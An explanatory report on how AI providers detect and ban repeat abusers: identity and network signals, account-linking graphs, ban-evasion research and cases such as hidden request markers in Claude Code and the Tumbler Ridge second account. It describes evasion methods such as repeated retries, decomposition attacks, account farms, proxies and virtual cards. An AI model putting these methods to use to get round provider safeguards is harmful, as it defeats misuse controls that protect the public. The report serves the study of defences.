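# Enforcing AI Misuse Rules Against Repeat Offenders: Identity Signals, Network Signals and Their Limits

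## Why providers track the requester as well as the request

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models that write text and computer code. Their terms of use forbid certain purposes, such as breaking into networks or working towards a biological weapon. These providers enforce their rules in two ways. Per-request filters judge a single prompt or answer without regard to who made the request. Persistent enforcement restricts a requester's later requests, sessions or accounts, with measures ranging from extra checks to a permanent ban. The requester is the person, account, device or organisation behind a request, as far as the provider can tell.

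A provider sees only the data that a person's software sends and has to infer the rest. Misconduct is also uncertain, because a flag is an automated mark that a request may break the rules, not a finding that it did. OpenAI similarly tells users that a safety notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

### What arrives with a prompt

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the provider can also see which account they are logged in to, along with any email address, phone number or payment card they gave when opening it. A session token, a temporary code that the browser or app sends with each message, links the messages that follow one login. The provider also has the prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the model's answer. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) gives an early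 list of such data for AI services sold over the internet, which includes the request, the response, the start time, the client's IP address, the size of the input and the computing resources used. Providers already hold some of this because they bill by use.

An IP address is the number from which a request reaches the provider. It may stand for one home or for thousands of people, because network address translation (NAT) lets several devices share one public address. The phones and laptops in most homes share an address this way, and internet providers use carrier-grade NAT to put many customers behind one address.

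Users can also change their address on purpose. A VPN (virtual private network) relays traffic so that the provider sees the relay's address instead of the user's. Many VPN relays sit in data centres, which makes them fairly easy to recognise. A residential proxy relays traffic through ordinary households' connections, so the request appears to come from somebody's home. Partly because addresses change so easily, online services also use device fingerprints. A device fingerprint is a set of browser, hardware and connection traits, such as screen size, time zone and installed fonts, that a service can use to recognise a device after the user has switched address or account.

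Much of the traffic comes through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software call another's, rather than through a chat window. If a firm builds a homework app on an OpenAI model, the firm's servers forward all its pupils' prompts, and OpenAI sees a single customer account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, therefore recommends that the firm attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable string for each end user, made by scrambling the username or email address so that OpenAI does not learn it. For visitors who have not logged in, the firm can send a session ID instead. The identifier is optional, but without it OpenAI has much less information for telling pupils apart.

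### What a single request cannot reveal

Some questions are harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies. Their prompts can be identical, so a filter that checks only the prompt must either refuse both or answer both. Explanations that users add to the prompt don't solve this, because anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory.

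The same question can also be one piece of something larger. A model that would refuse to explain how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection might well answer a series of mundane questions that together cover the same ground, and the abuser can assemble the answers elsewhere. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points to a precedent in banking. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers spread their payments over several days or accounts, and lawmakers responded by making the splitting itself a crime. A bank can notice the splitting only if it connects the payments to one customer. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that judging each request alone cannot stop decomposition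 attacks on AI services, and that an effective defence also needs something such as a reliable way to link identities or a cost for creating new ones.

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that abusers may use different AI models at different points in their work. In that case, even a provider with perfect records would have evidence of only part of the work.

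Volume also matters. One political comment written by a chatbot is unremarkable, but thousands posted under invented names make up an influence operation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together for signs of account-level problems. The company uses this method to monitor potential cyber misuse and the use of Claude's ability to operate a computer, because some behaviour looks like a violation "only in aggregate".

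Finally, an abuser who is refused can reword the request and try again within seconds. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, accounts for this by giving automated attackers *n* attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so allowing more attempts can only make the test harder. But repeated attempts also leave evidence. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a company's travel assistant for a phishing email, supposedly as a security test, and keeps steering the conversation back towards it after several refusals. A series of near-duplicates of refused prompts is a strong sign that someone is looking for a gap in the safeguards, but a system can detect it only if it has kept the refused prompts.

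### What closing an account changes

Retrying makes a filter much less effective. Suppose a filter catches 95% of bad requests, so a single try succeeds one time in twenty. The chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so at least one gets through about 92% of the time. Even if the filter missed only 1% of bad requests, an abuser who made 50 tries would still succeed about 40% of the time.

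Now suppose the provider closes the account at the third flag. The abuser succeeds only if one of the first three tries gets through, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. On average, the abuser needs about seven accounts (1/0.14) per success. With the better filter, the abuser needs about 34, so the two defences reinforce each other.

The abuser still needs 20 tries on average because the ban has not improved the filter. But the abuser used to lose almost nothing by making those tries, and now they use up accounts.

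This result assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. A filter will often give the same verdict on nearly identical prompts, so 50 tries amount to fewer than 50 independent ones. But an abuser who learns from each refusal will do better on later tries, including those made from the next account. I don't expect these two effects to cancel exactly, so the 14% is best read as an illustration.

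The other assumption is that the provider doesn't link a new account to the abuser's earlier ones. If the provider does recognise each new account as the same abuser's, perhaps from a payment card or a device fingerprint, and closes it at the first flag, the abuser needs about 18 accounts per success.

The value of persistent enforcement therefore depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Seven replacement accounts take a little over an hour at ten minutes each, but two weeks at two days each. Account farms, operations that create or buy accounts in bulk, exist to make this easy. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, another guide for developers, says that when a firm building on its models blocks an end user, the block works only if the firm also stops that user from opening a new account.

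*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the UK government's AI Security Institute, turns this reasoning into a method of measurement. It describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. The developer pays testers to get forbidden answers out of the model. The testers keep their accounts throughout, but whenever they would have lost one, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

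The penalty then enters a simple model of the abuser's project. Suppose the project needs *r* answers and an abuser could collect *Q* of them a day without safeguards. The work would then take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards it takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the total time spent on evasion, including replacing accounts. Safeguards reduce risk because some would-be abusers will give up when the total grows too long. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It still helps explain why counting bans can mislead, since a thousand bans add almost nothing to *E*(*r*) if each account takes a minute to replace.

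Strict rules can also penalise people who have done nothing wrong. Constitutional Classifiers, a filter developed at Anthropic, wrongly refuse around 0.5% of harmless queries, according to a figure Wybitul cites. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have about an 88% chance of getting three or more flags. A lifetime limit of three flags would therefore close the accounts of most heavy users. OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5 and later models is more lenient. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days.

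### From watching customers to acting on them

Javadi and colleagues proposed monitoring customers for misuse in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, with face recognition as their main example. A single request to find the faces in a photograph means little, but a high rate of such requests, a large number of different faces, or repeated searches for one person across unrelated images might mean that the customer is running a surveillance system. To catch unforeseen kinds of misuse, they suggested comparing a customer's activity with their past behavior and with that of other customers. They presented this as a concept for others to develop, and stressed that such patterns would often only indicate possible misuse.

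By 2025 the relevant evidence had grown into a longer list. Shah and colleagues name six inputs that may help to detect misuse:

- the user's prompt
- the model's initial response, which the user may never see
- the earlier part of the same interaction
- the user's past interactions with AI models
- other users' past interactions with AI models
- background information about the user

A strictly per-request filter can use only the prompt and the response, while one that follows a whole conversation can also use the earlier turns. The other inputs on the list require memory across conversations or knowledge of who the user is. Shah and colleagues add that a developer may want to use only some of these inputs because of cost, privacy and the friction that identity checks cause.

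OpenAI now screens both requests and accounts. For GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier scans messages for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics and passes the relevant ones to a slower model, which can block a response. Separately, accounts that reach defined risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. Repeated attempts at exploit chaining (combining several software flaws into one attack) can count against an account even where a single question would not. According to a help page for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, extra checks can start because of the current request or because of many recent requests that the system rated as risky. In the second case, the checks may run for a time on every request from the account, whatever its subject.

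Persistent enforcement of this kind happens in steps, and a mistake in one step can affect the later ones. If seven accounts send bad prompts and all show the same device fingerprint, the provider may treat the fingerprint as a signal that one operator is behind them all. This step is called linking. In the scoring step, the provider combines the accounts' records into a reputation score, a running estimate of how likely a requester is to misuse the service, based on past behaviour and signals. The provider then restricts access based on the score. The restriction may be mild or temporary. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. But the fingerprint may belong to a common model of school laptop, and an eighth account with the same fingerprint may belong to a pupil who has never sent a bad prompt. The pupil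 would then inherit the score and the restriction, and an appeal may be the only way to correct the mistake.

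## What each identity and network signal can show

The pupil with the shared school laptop was the victim of a merge error, in which a provider treats different people as one requester and harms those who have done nothing wrong. In a split error, the provider treats one person as several, which lets banned people back in. Every signal can cause both errors. If a provider identifies people by IP address, for example, a family on one home connection looks like one person, while a commuter whose phone switches from home Wi-Fi to mobile data looks like two.

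How often a signal leads to each error depends on how many people share it, how long it stays the same and how hard it is to change. This table gives typical values, which vary a good deal between countries and services.

| Signal | How the provider gets it | Who may share it | How long it lasts | What it takes to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | The user enters it and clicks a confirmation link | Usually one person, sometimes a team | Years | A few minutes, free |
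| Phone number | The user enters a code that arrives by text message | One person or a family | Often years | A new SIM card or a rented number |
| Payment card | The user enters it to pay | One person, a family or a company's staff | A few years, until it expires | A new card or a virtual card number |
| Cookie or session token | The site stores it in the browser, which sends it back | Everyone who uses that browser profile | Minutes to months | Seconds, free |
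| Device fingerprint | Code on the page reads browser and hardware traits | Everyone with the same model and settings | Until an update or a change of settings | Another browser or device, or software that fakes the traits |
| IP address | It arrives with every connection | One home, or thousands of people | Minutes to months | A VPN, a proxy or a switch to mobile data |
| Network operator and country | The provider looks up the IP address in a database | All of an operator's customers, or a whole country | Until the user moves or changes operator | A VPN or proxy in another country |
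| Connection signature | The user's software reveals it when it opens an encrypted connection | Everyone with the same version of the software | Until the software changes | Other software, or a tool that imitates a browser |
| Active hours and language | The provider reads them from timestamps and prompts | Millions of people | Years | Scheduled requests or a translation tool |

### Email addresses, phone numbers and cards

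Anyone can open a new email account in minutes, and some websites hand out disposable addresses that don't require an account. Okta, a company that sells login software, found several disposable-address domains among the sign-ups to an AI video service with a free trial. Between June 2023 and July 2026, the service's logs recorded over 105,000 sign-up attempts, probably by bots, from only 251 IP addresses, or about 420 attempts per address. Fresh email addresses can make such attempts look like thousands of separate people, but in this case the IP addresses showed how concentrated the attempts were.

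The most common email domain was qq.com, which is popular in China, and the most common VPNs included one that many Chinese internet users favour. Okta concluded that people in China were very probably getting around regional restrictions. That is reasonable for the group as a whole, but these signals are weak evidence about any one person, since a Chinese student in Paris, for example, may well have kept a qq.com address.

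A phone number costs more to replace, because a new one usually requires a SIM card or a rental fee. Operators also reassign abandoned numbers to new customers, so a provider that bans a number may eventually lock out a stranger. A bank has usually checked the identity of a payment card's holder, but banks and payment apps also issue virtual cards, extra card numbers that a customer can create on demand. If a card is stolen, the provider may blame its real owner for the abuse.

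Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case of someone changing all of these at once. It attributes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The accounts used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards, so one organisation's traffic could pass for that of thousands of unrelated households. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

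### Cookies, keys and device fingerprints

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser and receives back on each visit. The website can use it to recognise the browser very reliably, and will treat several people as one only if they share a browser, as users of a library computer do. But a user can delete the cookie in seconds, so it works mainly on people who aren't trying to hide.

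Software that calls a model through an API usually identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that belongs to the customer's account. Anyone who steals the key looks like that customer. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider that went by the key alone would have blamed the company it was stolen from. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire after a short time, which would reduce how long a thief could pass as the customer.

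Device fingerprints are harder to shed than cookies because they depend on the device's characteristics rather than on data a website has stored on it. It is less clear how well they distinguish people. Early studies found that most browser fingerprints were unique, but their samples came largely from visitors to websites built to test browser privacy. In 2018 Gómez-Boix and colleagues found that a far smaller share were unique in a much larger set of fingerprints from visitors to an ordinary website.

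The size of the sample matters as well as its makeup. Suppose one device in 100,000 has a certain combination of traits. In a sample of 10,000 devices, a device with that combination has about a 90% chance of being the only one. In a sample of two million, about 20 devices will have it, and among 500 million devices on a service, about 5,000 will. A fingerprint that was unique in a study may therefore be shared by thousands of users of a large chatbot.

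Fingerprints also vary in how distinctive they are. Someone with rare fonts and an unusual graphics card stands out, but two new phones of the same model with the same language setting may look identical. This makes fingerprints less useful for enforcement, because the easiest people to recognise are hobbyists and developers with unusual set-ups, while an account farm can buy 200 identical phones.

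The software signature of a connection can only help show whether a request comes from the program it names. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, in an order that is often typical of that program. If a request names Chrome but the list matches a scripting tool, the two contradict each other. The signature can't identify a person, because everyone with the same version of Chrome may send the same list.

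Programs also put identifying text in their requests. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek searched incoming requests for such text to find customers who were using coding tools like Claude Code. DeepSeek then passed some of those requests on to Anthropic's Claude without telling the customers.

### IP addresses and locations

A home IP address can last longer than many users expect. In 2020 Mishra and colleagues found that most of the people they followed kept at least one address for more than a month. A person may also keep returning to the same few addresses, such as those of a home, an office and a phone. A provider that notices this pattern can link visits that it could not link using a single address.

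It is also hard to tell from an IP address how many people use it. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues measured how unevenly web traffic is spread across addresses. They sampled one in every thousand requests that reached Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for roughly a fifth of all websites, on 26 February 2025. After they removed bots and a few countries with too little data, the sample covered about 196 million addresses. The busiest 5% of addresses sent 55% of the requests, so on average each sent about 23 times as many as an address outside that group.

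Many of the busy addresses probably belong to shared connections, but the study counted requests, not people, so some could belong to single households that use the web a lot. The concentration of requests differed between countries without an obvious pattern, so a provider can't infer from the country how many people share an address. Habib and colleagues compare an IP address to a street address, which also doesn't reveal how many people or businesses use the building.

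The country a provider infers from an address can also be wrong. Anthropic says that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. An app studio based in China sent its traffic through a relay in the United States. The studio ran over 20 dating apps on which Claude wrote messages for invented people, and at least 25,000 users talked to these personas in two weeks in April 2026.

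The dating case also shows why a provider would use such unreliable signals. The prompts looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. But most of the accounts were connected to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its broader checks for account abuse. It looks for proxy networks using metadata (information about requests other than their text) and signs of irregular activity. Signs of resale or access from an unsupported country can also lead to an identity check.

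VPN use is a weaker clue than any of these signals, since many companies require it and many people use it for privacy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) is appropriately cautious in describing a banned user who wanted promotional material for a social media monitoring tool. It says only that the user was "possibly using a VPN" to reach the service from China.

### Language and working hours

The text of prompts can suggest where a user is even when their IP address doesn't. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts used to draft emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese, were active mostly during mainland Chinese business hours and connected through VPNs.

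Hong Kong keeps the same time as the mainland, so the working hours were consistent with the cover story. But the users prompted in Simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland, whereas people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones. OpenAI took this as a sign that the operators were on the mainland. These clues don't rule out Singapore, which also uses Simplified characters and keeps the same time.

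Other cases in the same report show that the language of a user's prompts is not a reliable guide to their location. One operation produced comments in Argentinian Spanish about the arrest of an alleged Russian cult leader. A user in Pakistan prompted in English, while the others mainly prompted in Russian, and OpenAI traced parts of the work to Armenia and Uruguay. In another operation, a user who was probably in Russia wrote mostly in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions from a manager.

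Users sometimes reveal who they are in their prompts. In a network that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, a few people identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" in a request for tax advice. This may be stronger evidence than any network signal, but only a provider that can read the prompts can use it.

### Combining signals

If every signal is unreliable, combining several can help, but how much depends on whether they fail for separate reasons.

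Suppose a provider has banned someone who then returns among a million unrelated new accounts. The provider has three signals. On each of them, the returning person matches the old account 80% of the time, and an unrelated account matches it 1% of the time by chance. If the errors are independent, the provider can choose between these rules:

| Rule for treating an account as the banned person's | Chance of recognising the banned person | Unrelated accounts that also match |
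|---|---|---|
| One particular signal matches | 80% | about 10,000 |
| At least one of the three matches | 99% | about 29,700 |
| At least two of the three match | 90% | about 300 |
| All three match | 51% | about 1 |

A stricter rule reduces merge errors but increases split errors. The two-signal rule produces fewer of both than a single signal does. But it still matches about 300 innocent accounts for every guilty one, so it would be a poor basis for an automatic ban.

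If the errors are completely dependent, all three signals match whenever one does. Every rule then gives the same result as a single signal (80% and 10,000), because the other two matches add no information.

Real signals are somewhere in between. Pupils at one school may have the same laptop model, IP address, language and active hours because they go to the same school, so a match on all four is far less informative than it looks. Signals also change together when a user tries to evade detection. Turning on a VPN changes the IP address, the network operator and often the country, and a new laptop replaces both the cookies and the fingerprint. A provider therefore gains most from pairs of signals that a user would have to change separately, such as a payment card and a device fingerprint.

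### The hidden markers in Claude Code

An episode in 2026 involved another such pair, the IP address and the computer's clock. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on the user's own computer. On 30 June, a web developer known as Thereallo (2026) published *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, an analysis of code in the assistant that marked certain requests without telling the user. Anthropic restricts the use of its services in China, and it was also trying to stop distillation, in which another company trains its own model on Claude's answers.

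The check ran only if the user had told Claude Code to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's own. Companies do this to pass their staff's requests through an internal server, and resellers ask their customers to do it. The program then ran three tests:

- whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi
- whether the custom address was on a built-in list, which included Chinese companies and known resellers
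- whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI lab or a related keyword, such as "deepseek"

Claude Code normally gives the model the date at the start of its work. If the time zone matched, the program wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. If the address matched, it replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three near-identical characters, depending on which address tests had succeeded. Together, the two changes gave eight combinations, enough to record the yes-or-no results of all three tests. Hiding data in ordinary-looking text like this is called steganography.

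Okta later described the system as one for "Asian time zones", but the code checked for only two settings, both Chinese. There was some logic to checking the time zone, because a VPN changes the IP address but normally leaves the computer's time zone setting alone, so the setting may not match a false location. The setting's name also distinguishes Shanghai from Singapore, even though their clocks show the same time.

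The tests overlapped, however. Any web address ending in ".cn" matched the address list. A developer in a European firm's Shanghai office, working through an internal server with a .cn address, would have matched on both the time zone and the list because the office is in China. That may be relevant to Anthropic's regional restrictions, but the second match adds very little evidence that the developer is reselling access or copying the model. A university server called "deepseek-test" would have matched the keyword test without belonging to any AI lab.

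The public explanation came from Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar. In a post on X, quoted in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026), he called the code an "experiment" from March. He said it was meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove it. *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays a user's finding that the code had been present since a version released on 2 April and that its address list had 147 entries. Anthropic scheduled the code's removal for the 2 July release. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that, as of 7 July, the company had not published a detailed account of the feature.

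Thereallo did not object to detecting resellers, but argued that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field. Resellers could have removed a documented field, but they could also defeat the hidden version, once they knew about it, by changing a time zone or renaming a server. Secrecy seems to have delayed this by about three months. Thereallo thought the people most likely to remain detectable were ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups, and that hidden signals made Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe.

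The discovery also made some customers trust Anthropic less. Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code at work from 10 July because of "back-door risks", according to a report in a newspaper that Alibaba owns (Shen, 2026, *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*). Anthropic had accused Alibaba of a record distillation campaign the month before, so Alibaba may have had other reasons for the ban.

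### What zero data retention removes

Some business customers don't want a provider to keep their prompts, which may include a hospital's patient records or a law firm's client secrets. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store prompts and answers once it has handled a request. Terms differ, and some contracts make exceptions for content that breaks the rules.

The provider can still run a filter while it handles each request. It also knows who pays, how much they use the service and usually which addresses they connect from. But it can no longer connect retries or the pieces of a decomposition attack across conversations, or search old conversations after learning about a new kind of abuse. It also loses clues from the language of prompts unless it extracts them while handling each request.

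Anthropic lists "ZDR abuse", the misuse of zero data retention, among the ways researchers linked to adversarial states evade its controls. It argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require some stored data as well as signals about accounts and institutions. The company describes searching 30 days of activity associated with such states' institutions and finding about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had possible military or other harmful uses. The search required stored records, but its result also supports customers who want their prompts deleted, because most of the work it exposed was legitimate.

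A provider could compromise by storing only the number of flags on an account and deleting the text. The count would be enough to close an account at its third flag, but investigators could no longer check the prompts to see whether the flags were right, and a customer who appealed would have to rely on their own copy.

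## Linking accounts to the same operator

After banning an account, a provider usually wants to know whether the same operator runs others. To find out, it can build a graph in which each account is a point and a line, called an edge, joins any two accounts that share a signal, such as a payment card. The provider weights each edge by how strongly the shared signal suggests a common operator and removes the weak edges. Accounts that remain connected, directly or through other accounts, form a cluster. The provider then uses a reviewer or an automatic rule to decide what happens to the accounts in it.

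### Weighing a shared signal

Suppose that two of a service's 10 million accounts, A and B, have paid with a card that no other account has used. Two others, C and D, have connected from a university campus address that 20,000 accounts use. If the provider linked every pair of accounts that shared an address, that campus alone would produce about 200 million links. Even if 1,000 people there ran two accounts each, only one link in 200,000 would connect accounts run by the same person.

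A provider can discount common signals simply by giving each signal a weight of log₂(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts on the service and *n* is the number that share the signal. The weight rises by one each time the signal becomes twice as rare. The card gets a weight of about 22 and the campus address about 9. If the provider keeps only edges with a weight of at least 15, A and B form one cluster, while C and D stay apart.

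When two accounts share several signals, the provider can add the weights, but the total will be too high if those signals tend to occur together. Suppose C and D also have the same device fingerprint, which 5,000 accounts share. On its own, the fingerprint has a weight of about 11, which brings the total to 20, and the provider links two strangers. But perhaps the university sells that laptop to its students, and 2,000 of the 5,000 accounts are on campus. One campus account in ten then has the fingerprint, so for two accounts already known to be on campus, it should add only log₂(10), or about 3. The corrected total is about 12, which is below the threshold.

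The link between A and B is much stronger, but it shows only that they share a payer. A mother may be paying for her son's account. A reviewer could check whether B appeared just after A was banned and was used for the same work.

### Accounts that act together

Social networks faced this problem long before AI companies did. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used to find groups of fake or hijacked accounts. It linked accounts by matching their actions. Two actions matched if they involved the same object, such as an IP address or a followed Instagram account, and happened within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

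SynchroTrap then measured how much of two accounts' activity matched over a longer period, such as a week. If the accounts performed *a* and *b* actions and *m* matched, their similarity was *m*/(*a* + *b* − *m*). Two accounts that each logged in 10 times from one address, with eight matches, would score 8/12, or 0.67. The system discarded pairs that scored below a threshold, treated each group of accounts that remained connected as a cluster, and marked the large clusters as malicious. Cao and colleagues reasoned that operators have deadlines and a limited supply of machines, so their accounts tend to act at the same times and from the same places.

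In August 2013, SynchroTrap caught more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed between 99.0% and 100% of the accounts as malicious, depending on the type of activity. The lowest figure was for fake "likes" on Facebook pages, where a 1% error rate would mean about 7,300 innocent accounts among the 730,000 caught. Facebook's response to large groups was fairly mild, a CAPTCHA that a real user could pass.

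These figures don't measure how many malicious accounts the system missed. An operator could avoid detection by spreading actions over more addresses or more time. Cao and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of accounts that could avoid detection at a single address, but with one-hour windows over a week, their formula gives more than 10⁴⁹ accounts. Their economic argument is more useful in practice, because an operator who spreads out the work pays more for machines and finishes later.

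The same method could help an AI provider find an account farm that runs hundreds of accounts on a schedule. It may even find accounts whose prompts look harmless. *EVILCOHORT* (2015), another system, identified accounts run by botnets (networks of hijacked computers) even if the accounts never posted anything malicious.

### Recognising someone who returns

SynchroTrap would be much less useful against one person who returns after a ban, because the old and new accounts are never active at the same time. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) studied this problem on Wikipedia in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*. They started with groups of accounts, each of which moderators had traced to one operator, and found 8,551 cases in which a banned account had a successor that moderators later banned too. The median successor appeared just under five days after the ban.

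The researchers compared what the accounts did, including which pages they edited and how they wrote. They didn't use IP or email addresses, which many moderators can't see. They measured most of their results by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen evader higher than a randomly chosen account of the other kind. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict which banned accounts will return | AUC 0.78 |
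| Tell an evader from an ordinary newcomer after three edits | AUC 0.85 |
| Tell an evader from other malicious accounts at the time of a ban | AUC 0.90 |
| Pick out an evader's earlier account from a list | Mean reciprocal rank 0.97 |

The last score averages 1 divided by the correct account's position in the model's ranking, so 0.97 means that the model nearly always ranked it first. But the test assumed that the account being matched belonged to an evader, and the list always contained the correct match. A provider looking at a new sign-up does not know whether either is true.

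The result for newcomers is closer to a provider's situation, but it is less impressive than it looks because the test data had about 57 ordinary newcomers for each evader. A model with an AUC of 0.85 might, for example, catch 73% of evaders while wrongly flagging 20% of ordinary newcomers. Only about one flag in 17 would then be correct, so a moderator would have to check each one.

The study also covers only evaders who were eventually caught, so the best disguised are missing. According to Reddit figures that Niverthi and colleagues cite, moderators there identify only 10% of evaders. In the study's own data, about a third of the new accounts lasted longer than the ones they replaced. The people behind these accounts swore less than before and chose less similar usernames, but they returned to the same pages even more than the less successful evaders did.

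An AI provider could likewise compare the subjects and style of prompts, if it has kept the banned account's text. It is uncertain how well this would work, because many unrelated users make similar requests. Millions of people ask a chatbot to fix their Python code, so two accounts that both do this are less likely to share an operator than two accounts that edit the same obscure Wikipedia article.

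### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her from ChatGPT, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, and then killed herself. The victims were her mother and half-brother, and a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the attacker's account in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy, but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

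OpenAI already had a system that looked for people who opened new accounts after a ban, including bans for violent activities. But OpenAI discovered the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to law enforcement.

The case shows that someone banned over violence could get back in despite a system meant to prevent it. Why the system failed is much less clear, because O'Leary did not explain how OpenAI matched the two accounts or which signals they shared. If the attacker changed her email address, device and connection, there may have been almost nothing to link. If she kept the same phone, the system may have found a match but scored it below its threshold. These failures would need different remedies, because lowering the threshold helps only if the accounts share a signal the system can detect.

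The timing suggests that OpenAI found the second account through the name, but a name is easier to use in an investigation than in routine screening. Once the police have identified an attacker, a company can examine every account with that name by hand. Running the same search for every banned user would bring up many strangers who share a banned user's name.

A single failure also can't show how often the system works, because the people it stops don't become news. Finding the second account might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI could have closed it and again decided not to call the police.

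O'Leary promised that OpenAI would strengthen its detection of returning users, give priority to the "highest risk offenders" and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its systems flag violence. She gave no target or deadline for these changes. She was more specific about police referrals, writing that under its newer criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police.

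One of the lawsuits that followed cites an OpenAI help article about deactivated accounts, which allegedly explained how to register again "immediately" with another email address or a sub-address, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's article with the same title did not contain this advice in June 2026, but another of its help pages from that month, *Can you reactivate my deleted account*, gave it to people who had deleted their own accounts.

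A sub-address is a variation on an existing email address, such as jane+new@example.com, and messages to it usually arrive in Jane's normal inbox. A provider could link it to the old address by removing "+new", but this method doesn't work for a completely new address.

Most of the litigation concerns the decision not to warn the police. The plaintiffs say that employees who reviewed the first account wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that suits filed in September also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled such a recommendation, which the company denies. British Columbia filed its own suit that month. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history.

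McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that on 18 November OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California must protect people threatened by a patient. The company replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also wants to keep thousands of the attacker's messages sealed. Those messages might show what she used ChatGPT for, but the court would need OpenAI's account and device records to learn why the company missed the second account.

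### Guilt by association

A provider that responds to a failure like this by linking accounts more readily risks cutting off people for someone else's conduct. The clustering method can make this risk much greater. SynchroTrap used single-linkage clustering, in which one strong edge is enough to join two groups. If a student's account has one mistaken edge to a farm of 300 accounts, it is grouped with the whole farm, and so is a flatmate's account that has an edge to the student's.

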